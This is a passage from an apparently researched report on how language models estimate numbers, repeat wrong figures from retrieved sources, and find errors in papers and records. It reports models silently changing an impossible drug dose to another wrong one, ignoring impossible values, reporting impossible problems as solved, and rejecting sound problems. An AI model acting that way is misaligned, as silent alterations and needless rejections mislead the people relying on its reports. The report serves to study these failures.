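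Web access did not reliably make the models' estimates more accurate. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77 per cent. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference could have been chance. The models had to estimate statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data and that do not appear in that form in any published source, so a search could easily turn up a figure for a slightly different group or year. The trial gives some support to the advice to make a Fermi estimate before looking at the reported figure, but it is too small to settle whether research assistants should estimate before they search.

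### Why asking again hardly helps

Asking a model the same question many times may do little to improve accuracy, even though averaging independent estimates improves it. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 copies of a model and found that 30 copies reduced error by a median of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer.

To explain this, they split each answer's log error into two parts. The shared part is the model's average log error on that question, and the random part is the rest of that answer's error. Suppose the true value is 1 million and a model answers 63 million, 100 million and 158 million. The log errors are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, so the shared part is 2.0 and the random parts are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Averaging the logarithms of the answers cancels the random parts and gives 100 million, which is still a hundred times too large.

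Let *A* be the variance of the shared part across questions and *B* the variance of the random part. If *N* answers to a question differ only by independent random errors, the variance of their average is:

$$\text{variance} = A + \frac{B}{N}$$

For the median model, *A* was 90.6 per cent of the total. With the total set to 1, a single answer has a variance of 0.906 + 0.094 = 1, and the average of 30 answers has a variance of 0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909. The typical error is roughly the square root of the variance, so averaging reduces it by only about 5 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič mainly measured the average size of the error, counting any error above five powers of ten as five. On this measure, the median gain was 1.7 per cent. If the models had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question, averaging 30 answers would have cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

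Averaging works better when more of the error is random. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) took the median of many guesses from each model and found large gains for weak models but none for the strongest. Its questions included counting objects in containers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used 15 of those questions, one model's error fell by 21.7 per cent, but the median gain was still only 2.1 per cent.

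Different models also tend to make the same errors. The average errors of any two models on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, after adjusting for a few extreme questions. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams made up of copies of a single one of those models. But none of the 4,928 combinations did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead them all in the same way. Mistakes in the answer key explain only a little of the similarity in their errors.

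When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but the error they shared was essentially unchanged. Someone who saw five copies agree on a figure might take that as confirmation, even though all five had started with the same mistake.

All 15 models tended to overestimate numbers below about 2 million and underestimate numbers above it. Cerrillos used about 5.1 billion litres of water in 2019, and for a number that large, the trend predicts an estimate roughly 5 to 40 times too low, depending on the model. The mislabelled figure of 5.1 million litres is much closer to 2 million, so a model that guessed the town's total directly would be biased towards accepting it. The trend accounts for only about 17 per cent of the models' shared error, and a model could avoid it here by starting from one person's daily water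 use, which it is likely to know.

### Do models know how far off they might be?

Checking a figure against an estimate also requires a sense of how reliable the estimate is. Researchers test this by asking a model for an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability, then counting how often it does. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for American school students. On average, the models' 99 per cent intervals contained the answer only about 65 per cent of the time.

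Raising the stated probability also barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's 90 per cent intervals contained it 63 per cent of the time, and its 99 per cent intervals 64 per cent. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it draws on only part of the range of possible answers, so its intervals leave out the extremes whatever the stated probability.

Errors in the answer key may account for some of these misses. For one example question, the key gives 10<sup>13</sup> as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres. A penny is 19 millimetres across and takes up about 3.6 square centimetres in a square grid, so the answer is about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, some 30 times the key's figure. A model that gave a narrow interval around the correct answer would be marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič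 likewise flagged 5.5 per cent of the realFP answers as possible errors. Such errors would have to be far more common to explain a shortfall of 34 percentage points.

Newer models are overconfident too. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that six frontier models gave inaccurate and overconfident estimates of real-world statistics, and Hobor and colleagues found the same in later models. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts by models that could search for information, and *CausalDS* (2026) asked models to estimate the size of causal effects from data.

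| Test | Model | What it estimated | Stated probability | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Fermi questions | 99% | 64% |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Population statistics | 95% | 20% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Population statistics | 95% | 43% |
| *QuantSightBench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Forecasts | 90% | 79% |
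| *CausalDS* | GPT-6 Astra | Causal effects | 95% | 46% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models from the table. The forecasting result is the most encouraging, and *QuantSightBench* also found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The result for GPT-6 Astra is based on few questions, and the model worked from data rather than general knowledge.

Overconfidence would make a model raise false alarms. If its errors follow a normal curve and its 95 per cent intervals contain the truth only 44 per cent of the time, its errors are more than three times as spread out as those intervals imply. Suppose the standard deviation of its errors is 1 order of magnitude, but the model uses 0.3. With the earlier assumption that one figure in 500 contains a slip, it would calculate a 34 per cent chance that a tenfold gap between its estimate and the source's figure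 is due to a slip, when the correct chance is 0.3 per cent.

Intervals that miss the truth too often can be corrected without changing the model. Both Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which measures how far the model's intervals miss on questions with known answers, then widens later intervals enough to contain the truth as often as they should. The corrected intervals contained the truth about as often as their stated probabilities implied. The method needs known answers to similar questions, though, so a correction worked out on health statistics may not suit a town's water use.

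Widening the intervals also doesn't make the estimates any more accurate. If a model's corrected 95 per cent interval for a town's water use runs from a hundredth of its estimate to a hundred times its estimate, the spread is about 1, so even a thousandfold gap isn't strong evidence of a slip.

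## When a source gives a wrong number, do models repeat it?

Language models learn many facts in training, and in *retrieval-augmented generation* a search tool adds text from documents to the question. When a figure in a document disagrees with the model's estimate, even a good one, the model has to choose between them. The model may have learned a fact that is now out of date, or the document may contain a misprint.

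Models usually answer more accurately when they rely on documents. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 42 per cent of exam questions correctly from memory and 99 per cent when it had a document containing the correct answer. When the document contained a wrong answer, it scored 27 per cent. The *adoption rate* measures this kind of harm as the share of cases in which a model gives a wrong value from a document as its own answer.

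### Numbers multiplied by up to ten

The founding test, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), asked six models 1,294 questions, first without any document and then with one that contained the answer. It also altered the answer in the document and asked again. It multiplied drug doses, Olympic records and figures in news stories by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10. It moved years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with others that ranged from believable to comical.

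When GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory but the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer in 61 per cent of cases. The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-3.5, 53 for Llama 3, 49 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 40 for Claude Sonnet and 31 for Claude Opus, all in their early 2024 versions. When the document was right and its own answer was wrong, Opus used the document 90 per cent of the time, as often as GPT-4o did, so its lower error rate did not come from ignoring documents.

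Models adopted the altered value less often when it was further from their own answer. They also adopted it less often when they were more confident in their answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability the model gave to the words of that answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered reliance on the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic and model.

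One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, and then responded to different versions of the document as follows:

| Factor | Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 0.4 | 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 1 (unaltered) | 30 mg | 30 mg |
| 1.5 | 45 mg | 45 mg |
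| 10 | 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected both tenfold errors but adopted the overdose of 45 mg. Distance from its own answer of 20 mg cannot fully explain this, because it rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg (a factor of 1.67) than 45 mg is (a factor of 2.25). The question does not count towards the 61 per cent, because GPT-4o's own answer was wrong.

ClashEval provides less evidence about scale errors than its headline figure of 61 per cent suggests, because that figure also covers answers that are names and places. Only two of the ten factors it used to alter numbers, 0.1 and 10, change a number enough to count as scale errors, and a rough estimate would seldom reveal the other eight. Wu and colleagues tested no factor above ten, whereas the Cerrillos figure was wrong by a factor of a thousand. If models kept adopting wrong numbers less often as the error grew, they would repeat thousandfold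 errors less often than tenfold ones, but only where they had some idea of the right value.

The answer key is not entirely reliable either. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from web pages, and one of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres. That is about 730 kilometres an hour, and real skaters take about twelve minutes. When the document gave a time about ten times as long, 8 minutes 10 seconds, GPT-4o adopted it. The researchers marked this as wrong, although it was much closer to the truth than the answer in the key. One example does not show how common such errors are, but the accuracy of the adoption rates depends on the accuracy of the key.

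Research assistants usually read more than one document, so Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to each question. The rate at which models adopted the source's error fell from 58 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o and from 29 to 24 per cent for Claude Opus. But the extra text made both models less likely to use a correct document when they needed it, with Opus's rate falling from 90 to 78 per cent.

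### Do newer models do better?

*RAGSTRESS*, from October 2026, covers newer models. Yang and colleagues turned multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects into short reference articles, each stating which option was correct. They had another model rewrite the articles to present a wrong option as correct. Five systems each answered 700 questions, with instructions that did not mention errors.

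Depending on the system, the wrong articles overturned 25 to 72 per cent of the answers it had got right with a correct article. Those shares include questions the system could not answer from memory, where it had no way to recognise the error. The drop from its score from memory to its score with wrong articles is closer to an adoption rate in ClashEval's sense. The last column below divides that drop by the score from memory, which gives the minimum share of remembered answers that the system lost.

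| System | Correct from memory | Correct with a right article | Correct with a wrong article | Remembered answers lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 64% |

Opus 4.6 did almost as well with wrong articles as with none, a large improvement on the models of 2024. The 5 per cent loss is uncertain, though, because Opus 4.6 scored 78.6 per cent from memory, which is surprisingly low for such a strong model. If the test understated what it knew, the true loss was larger. A Claude model wrote the false articles, which may have affected how the Claude systems responded to them.

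Higher accuracy from memory did not protect a system from wrong sources. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 from memory, but when shown substituted answers it got about two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly wrong. Whether the substituted answer was subtly or obviously wrong made little difference, which seems to contradict ClashEval. But a model assigned the "subtle" and "obvious" labels, and no human checked them. Every wrong answer was also one of the exam's four options, so none could be as absurd as a dose multiplied by a thousand.

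The "numeric typo" condition in *RAGSTRESS* provides little evidence about whether models repeat a source's wrong numbers. The researchers altered digits in the article, turning 100 into 10 or 1,000, for example, and the systems still scored 89 to 96 per cent. However, the article still named the correct option by its letter, so a system could be marked correct for copying the letter C without noticing that the number beside it had changed. Figures inherited from ordinary sources come with no letter to copy.

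The evidence on full research agents is less encouraging. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues found that one misleading document raised the share of reports adopting a false conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7 per cent across six open-source set-ups. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports with one misleading document and 54 per cent with three.

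### Accepting, ignoring, correcting or questioning a value

Tests like ClashEval score only the final answer, but what a model tells its reader also matters. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) scored this in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They took messages about patients from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and replaced one number in each with an impossible one. A model passed if it openly questioned the value or made its advice conditional on the value being right, and failed if it accepted, ignored or silently corrected the value.

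The same four responses are open to a research assistant that finds the Cerrillos document:

| Response | What the assistant would write | Result under Pan and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The data centre would use 1,045 times as much water as the town. | Fail |
| Ignore | A description of the project that leaves out the town's figure. | Fail |
| Silently correct | The data centre would use 1.045 times as much water as the town. | Fail |
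| Openly question | The town's figure implies 0.16 litres per person a day, so the unit is probably cubic metres. | Pass |

In one example, a doctor asked for advice about a woman with a breast abscess. The researchers had changed her temperature from 39.2 to 48°C, which nobody could survive. OpenAI's o3 wrote a structured summary of how to treat the abscess and did not mention the temperature.

GPT-4o's response to another message shows why silent correction counts as a failure. A user asked it to edit a note about a man taking 25 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, twice a day. The researchers had changed the dose to 5 g, 200 times as much. GPT-4o wrote "5 mg" without comment and said it knew of no significant interactions at these doses. It had corrected the unit but not the number, so the new dose was a fifth of the real one. Anyone who knows the drug would notice that 5 g is wrong, but they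 would be far less likely to question 5 mg. In the Cerrillos example, a silent correction would have given the right figure, but a reader who followed the link would have found a different figure in the source, with no explanation for the change.

Pan and colleagues report that the six best models failed 76 per cent of the time on average. That figure covers traps based on irrelevant anecdotes and misleading opinions as well as impossible values, so it is not the failure rate for impossible values alone. A single criterion also covers accepting, ignoring and silently correcting an impossible value, so we cannot tell from the scores which response was most common.

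Models from autumn 2026 still sometimes correct errors without saying so. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports answers from Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 that matched the solution obtained by ignoring an impossible gauge reading. An engineer who received only the result would not know that one of the measurements was impossible. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a broader test of whether models given a text arguing for a false answer defer to it, push back or otherwise show signs of recognising the conflict.

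### Why a model may say nothing

A model may repeat a wrong number because its instructions tell it to stick to its sources. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on GPT-4 with three prompts. The strictest told it to use only the document, and the loosest told it to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew of the subject. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 relied on documents less, and its reliance fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. This result covers only one model, which is now old. Many research assistants have instructions closer to the strict prompt, because their developers want every claim to match a citation.

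Models may also repeat a wrong number because nobody asked them to check it. The user in the metoprolol case wanted an edited note, and the instructions in *RAGSTRESS* were deliberately neutral. Neither experiment gave models the same altered figure with and without a request to look for errors, so neither shows how many errors went unflagged because there was no such request. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* compares prompts with and without a warning, but it uses contradictory engineering data rather than figures copied from a source. It shows that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved, so a model that doesn't flag an error may still have noticed it. The lack of a request can't explain every miss, though. A multiple-choice version of Pan and colleagues' experiment told models to look for impossible values, and Claude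 Sonnet 4 still overlooked a hundredfold error in a blood test.

A model may also have no expectation of its own to compare the figure with. ClashEval supports this: models adopted more wrong values when they were less confident in their own answers. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the gap between topics. GPT-4o could answer 58 per cent of the drug questions from memory but only 9 per cent of the recent news questions, and for the rest of the news questions it had no correct figure to compare with the document's.

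That leaves untested the most important case for inherited errors, where a model doesn't remember the right number but could check the source's number with an estimate. Hardly any model will have memorised how much water Cerrillos used in 2019, but many could work out that 0.16 litres a day is too little for one person. ClashEval and *RAGSTRESS* compare documents with answers that models remember, and Pan and colleagues used values that anyone with medical training would recognise as impossible. None of the three shows whether a model will make such an estimate without being asked, or whether the estimate would be any good.

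### The risk of rejecting true figures

More sceptical models would also reject figures that are surprising but true, so scepticism alone would not solve the problem. In the olanzapine example, a model that always trusted its own figure of 20 mg would have avoided the overdose of 45 mg, but it would also have rejected the correct 30 mg. The risk is particularly high when facts change. When Venezuela removed six zeros from its currency in October 2021, every correct new price was a million times smaller than the old one, so a model trained on the old prices would have had good reason to doubt the new ones.

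Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simple correction. They compared how confident a model was in its answer with and without the document, ranked each confidence against others of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. With the correction, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong value in about 21 per cent of cases, down from 61. When the document was right, however, it kept its own wrong answer in about 17 per cent of cases, up from 4. These rates are double the published figures, which are shares of a pool in which the document was right half the time and the model the other half.

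Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the document is the one in error. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the document is wrong and the model is right, with the document right in the rest. The correction prevents more errors than it causes when:

$$0.394\,q > 0.128\,(1-q)$$

The two numbers are the unrounded fall in adoption and rise in wrong rejections. The inequality holds when *q* is above about 0.25, so the correction helps if document errors cause more than about a quarter of disagreements.

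For published figures, that is unlikely. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 figures, of which one in 500 is wrong, as in the earlier calculation. Like GPT-4o on ClashEval, it can give the correct figure from memory 47 per cent of the time. In about 93 cases the document is wrong and the assistant's own answer is right, and the correction prevents about 37 errors. But in about 53,000 cases the document is right and the assistant's answer is wrong, and the correction makes it reject about 6,800 more of those true figures, which is more than 180 for each error prevented.

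The balance is different when search results are poor. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which argues for setting a level of trust to suit the situation, cites an earlier study of commercial search results, *Astute RAG*. In that study, about 70 per cent of the passages did not contain the answer, and when the model and passage disagreed, the model was right 47.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, the correction would be worth using. But an inherited error usually comes from a relevant document that appears to contain the answer, and such documents deserve much more trust. The method in *Don't Pick a Winner* produced large gains when the document contained a wrong fact, but the paper warns that facts that change over time "need care".

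The correction is crude because it ignores how far apart the two answers are. A rule that rejected only figures that seemed a thousand times too large or too small would reject far fewer true ones. The correction also replaces the document's figure, when the assistant could report that figure and question it, so that the reader would still have the right number if the doubt were mistaken. But readers who see too many mistaken doubts will start to ignore them, as doctors did with medication alerts.

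Some recent models question many problems that are sound. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested models on engineering problems, some with data that broke a physical limit. Under one prompt, GPT-6 Luna rejected 31 flawed problems and 31 sound ones, so its rejections were no better than chance at identifying bad data. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 19 flawed problems under one prompt and 36 under another, but the second prompt also led it to reject 23 sound ones.

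Haiku 5.5's reasons for rejecting problems were more informative than the rejections themselves. Under the second prompt, it named a specific violation 28 times, and 22 of those problems were flawed. It cited only uncertainty or risk another 28 times, and 11 of those were flawed. A doubt therefore seems to deserve more attention if it states which limit a figure breaks, such as how much water a person needs in a day, than if it only warns that the figure may be unreliable.

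## Can models find wrong figures when asked to check?

A model that repeats a wrong figure while answering a question may still find it when asked to check. Checking can mean comparing a statement with its source, which the best models now do very well, or searching a document for mistakes with nothing to compare it with. Success rates on the second task range from almost zero to over 90 per cent, depending on the model, the request and the kind of mistake.

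### Comparing a statement with its source

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 1,500 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair comes from a scientific paper and contains at least one quantity. The second is a summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which Zhang had told to write either a correct summary or one with a particular kind of error. The checker has to give each pair one of five labels:

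| Label | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Makes the same claim, perhaps in other units | 95 °C becomes 368.15 K |
| Unit error | Uses a unit that measures the wrong kind of thing | 12 nanomoles per litre becomes 12 milligrams per millilitre |
| Scale error | Changes the amount by a factor of ten or more | 92% becomes 9.2% |
| Relation error | Reverses a comparison, attaches a value to the wrong thing or changes a number by less than a factor of ten | "After 24 hours" becomes "after 48 hours" |
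| Unsupported | Adds a claim that the source does not make | "The highest ever reported" |

Zhang's "unit error" is a dimension error, so a summary that mistook cubic metres for litres would count as a scale error instead.

Zhang scores each label with a measure called F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of pairs given the label that deserve it, with recall *R*, the share of pairs deserving the label that get it:

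$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro-F1 is the average of the five labels' F1 scores, and a perfect checker scores 1. Because each label counts equally, a checker can't score well by handling only the most common label. For example, 333 of the 1,500 summaries are correct, so a program that labels every summary as correct has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.222 and an F1 of 0.363 for that label. It scores zero on the other four labels, which makes its macro-F1 0.073.

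| Checker | Macro-F1 | F1 for scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.908 | 0.938 |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on the task | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| A program that extracts and converts quantities | 0.385 | 0.708 |
| MiniCheck, the best ready-made fact-checker | 0.295 | 0 |

Opus 4.7's small lead over GPT-5.5 may not be real, because Opus 4.7 supplied part of the answer key. Two other models labelled the pairs, and Opus 4.7 decided the 140 cases on which they disagreed. The key is still fairly reliable. A person who labelled 50 of the pairs agreed with it on 47, and the other three all involved changes of less than a factor of ten.

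Zhang's test cannot show that ready-made fact-checkers are unable to detect a wrong magnitude, as Zhang concludes from the zero that all six scored on scale errors. These programs only answer whether a source supports a statement. Zhang used a fixed rule to turn each "no" into an error label, and the rule could never produce "scale error". A fact-checker that rejected every summary containing a scale error would still have scored zero. VeriFastScore, one of the six, does seem to have missed these errors, because its scores are identical to those of a program that accepts everything.

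ModernBERT did nearly as well as the large models until Zhang rewrote the quantities in correct summaries in other units, for example changing 95 °C to 368.15 K. It recognised only 66 of 181 such summaries as correct (36.5 per cent) and labelled 99 of the others as scale errors, apparently because it compared the digits rather than the quantities. DeepSeek V4-Flash recognised 83.4 per cent. The weakness was easy to fix: adding about 155 rewritten examples to ModernBERT's training data raised its score to 98.2 per cent. Research assistants often convert units, and a checker with this weakness would report many correct conversions as errors.

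Like any faithfulness check, this test measures agreement with the source, so even a checker with a perfect score would accept the incorrect Cerrillos figure. If a summary gave the true amount, 5.1 million cubic metres, the checker would mark it as a scale error, because the utility's document appeared to give litres.

Comparing a claim with its source gets harder when the source is longer than a sentence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a legal citation supports the sentence it is attached to. The models nearly always noticed a citation to the wrong case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5 to 60.6 per cent of the hardest examples from court opinions, and 51.5 to 82.7 per cent of those from lawyers' briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same subject. A model might accept a figure from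 the wrong row of the right table for the same reason, though the study did not test this.

A checker also has to open the source. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 new astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning, including statements that misreported what a cited paper had found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, could download the cited papers but never did, and it found at most 27 per cent of these errors in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, a reviewing system that the same researchers built, has to read each cited paper, and it found 47 per cent. Reading the sources made no clear difference in machine learning, where three other systems found 58 to 60 per cent of the errors and Skepthical found 53. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew that literature well enough to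 recognise many false claims about it, but few models will know a municipal water table that well.

### Searching a paper for mistakes

Early results on finding errors in whole papers were very poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested in spring 2025, finding 21.1 per cent of the errors, while no other model found more than about 10 per cent. Only 6.1 per cent of o3's flags matched a listed error, so each match came with about 15 other flags.

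SPOT has no category for unit errors, but a model found one. Experts read through the flags on a few of the papers, including one about a family of porous materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged a surface area of 1,606 square centimetres per gram in that paper and said that the unit should be square metres, which are 10,000 times larger. The printed value was about 10,000 times smaller than those for the other materials in the family, and Son and colleagues concluded that it was probably a real misprint. The error was not on their list, so the scoring rules counted it as a false alarm. They saw models find no other genuine errors that were missing from the list.

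o3's flags on the same paper included a scale error that did not exist. The paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, yet its recipes used acid at 0.2 moles per litre, at least 12 times as strong. o3 called this a contradiction. The lower figures were for the final mixture and the higher one was for the acid before mixing, so they did not conflict. The paper mentioned the final concentration only once and did not show the calculation. A checker that looks only for large gaps between numbers will raise many alarms like this one.

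Newer models do much better on at least some of SPOT. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested on SPOT's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent in a single attempt. Google's tool, which splits a paper into parts and has agents examine each closely, found 89.7 per cent. These rates are not comparable with o3's 21.1 per cent, because they cover only one kind of error and Google's grader accepted any equivalent description of an error.

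The Google researchers did not measure precision on SPOT, but they surveyed authors who had tried an earlier version of the tool on papers they were about to submit to two conferences. Over 90 per cent found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56 per cent at one conference and 65 per cent at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate many false alarms because they know their own work well enough to dismiss them quickly, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar source has to investigate each one.

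Other researchers have planted errors in papers, so their results depend on which errors they chose. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. They then removed the errors that the same model rated as too easy or was able to find, which left 39 per cent of Gemini's errors and 7 per cent of GPT-5's. From these they made 713 test cases, all based on machine learning papers. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, identified the error with its first guess in 9 per cent of cases and within ten guesses in 39.1 per cent. Models would probably find ordinary slips more often, because the researchers selected these errors for being hard to find. *FLAWS* has no fixed categories of error, so it gives no separate rate for numerical errors.

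ScholScan, a test from Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Not Search, But Scan*, asks 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. One error is a dose given as 1.5 mg per kilogram in one figure and 15 mg in another. A second is treating a 200-microlitre sample of a liquid concentrated 200 times as equivalent to 20 millilitres of the original, when it should be 40. GPT-5 had the best score in the test's computation and formulas category, with 13.8 out of 100.

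That score understates how many errors the models found, because Li and colleagues also graded how well a model located the evidence and how many steps of the reference explanation it reproduced, and they deducted points for every unrelated error it reported. A model that found the right error and all the evidence, but reproduced half the reasoning and reported two unrelated errors, would score 40.5. Still, computation was one of the weaker categories for most models. GPT-5 scored 13.8 when given images of the pages but only 4.7 when given text extracted by software, which often garbles formulas and tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the text, so using page images doesn't reliably help.

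False alarms matter most in *SciReview*, a test in which experts planted conceptual errors in research texts. GPT-5.4 found 62 per cent of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10 per cent when a single false alarm disqualified a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45 per cent under the same rule. The model that finds the most errors may therefore be a poor choice for someone with little time to check its flags. *SciReview* deliberately excludes errors that a reader could settle by looking up a fact, so it provides little evidence about wrong units.

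### How much depends on the request

Zubeldia and colleagues provide the best evidence on planted numerical errors. The errors had three levels of severity. At the subtlest level, a number in the abstract differed from the main text in its second decimal place. The middle level included swapped digits and wrongly calculated percentages, and the most blatant errors included percentages that added up to more than 100. Each system reviewed the papers with either short instructions, which only asked for a referee's report, or detailed ones, which explained what to check and how.

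| System | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 58% | 4% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42% | 91% | 42% | 87% |

Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few points mean little. The effect of the instructions on Gemini and Claude Code is far too large to be chance. With the same model and tools, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations in the astrophysics papers when given the detailed instructions, but only read each paper and replied when given the short request. A general request for a review therefore doesn't show what a model can find, and someone who wants a model to check the arithmetic should ask for that. The instructions may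 not need to be long, since a condensed version worked about as well for GPT-5.5.

Training a model on reviews did not teach it to check numbers. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, found none of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and one in the machine learning papers.

The papers without planted errors showed how often the systems raised false alarms. Apart from two small models, fewer than 9 per cent of each system's flags on the astrophysics papers were clearly false. On the machine learning papers, the share was between 11.5 and 22.7 per cent for single models with the detailed instructions. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30 per cent clearly false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Other models did most of the judging, and a person checked the grading of detected errors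 on only one paper.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors of many kinds in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, more than any other system, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models found different ones. A human reviewer might find still more, because people and models flag largely different paragraphs (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, but Litvak did not check how many were right, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

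The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that a paper had reported all its measures. Spreadsheet inspectors also have the most trouble with omissions. The missing unit in the Cerrillos table was an omission too, and a checker has to notice that the unit is missing before it can ask about it.

### The black plastic spatula

A tenfold error in a 2024 *Chemosphere* study became a popular demonstration of what models could do. The study covered flame retardants in black plastic household items, including kitchen utensils. The researchers estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day from contaminated utensils. They compared this with a US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper printed 42,000.

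The error made the estimated intake about 83 per cent of the reference dose instead of about 8 per cent. News stories repeated the finding and advised people to throw out their black spatulas. The journal later published a correction, in which the researchers said the mistake did not affect their overall conclusion.

Few readers could have caught this error by asking whether the figure was plausible, since hardly anyone knows how much flame retardant is too much. But the paper gave both numbers, so readers could have caught it by redoing the multiplication. A journalist who read only the conclusion would have inherited the error without seeing the numbers needed to find it.

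After the error became public, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave the paper to OpenAI's o1 and asked it to check the mathematics carefully. It found the mistake. The prompt did not say where to look, but Mollick already knew that the paper contained an arithmetic error. Before the error was public, nobody would have known to choose that paper or make that request. A single success also does not show how many false alarms the same prompt would raise on other papers.

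The Black Spatula Project, a group of volunteers, used software to look for errors in papers that were not already known to be wrong. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* in March 2025 that the project had checked about 500 papers. A coordinator estimated that around 10 per cent of the errors the software flagged were false alarms. The volunteers were contacting the papers' authors privately and had not published the errors, so outsiders could not check that estimate or see how many errors involved units. The number of errors the software missed was also unknown. The volunteers' main difficulty was finding experts to confirm what it flagged.

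### Wrong doses and units in patient records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether models could spot dangerous mistakes by other models. The November study used a simulated hospital record system in which an AI agent looks up test results and orders drugs. Ghafouri took records of correctly completed tasks and planted one error in each of 416 copies. Six open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

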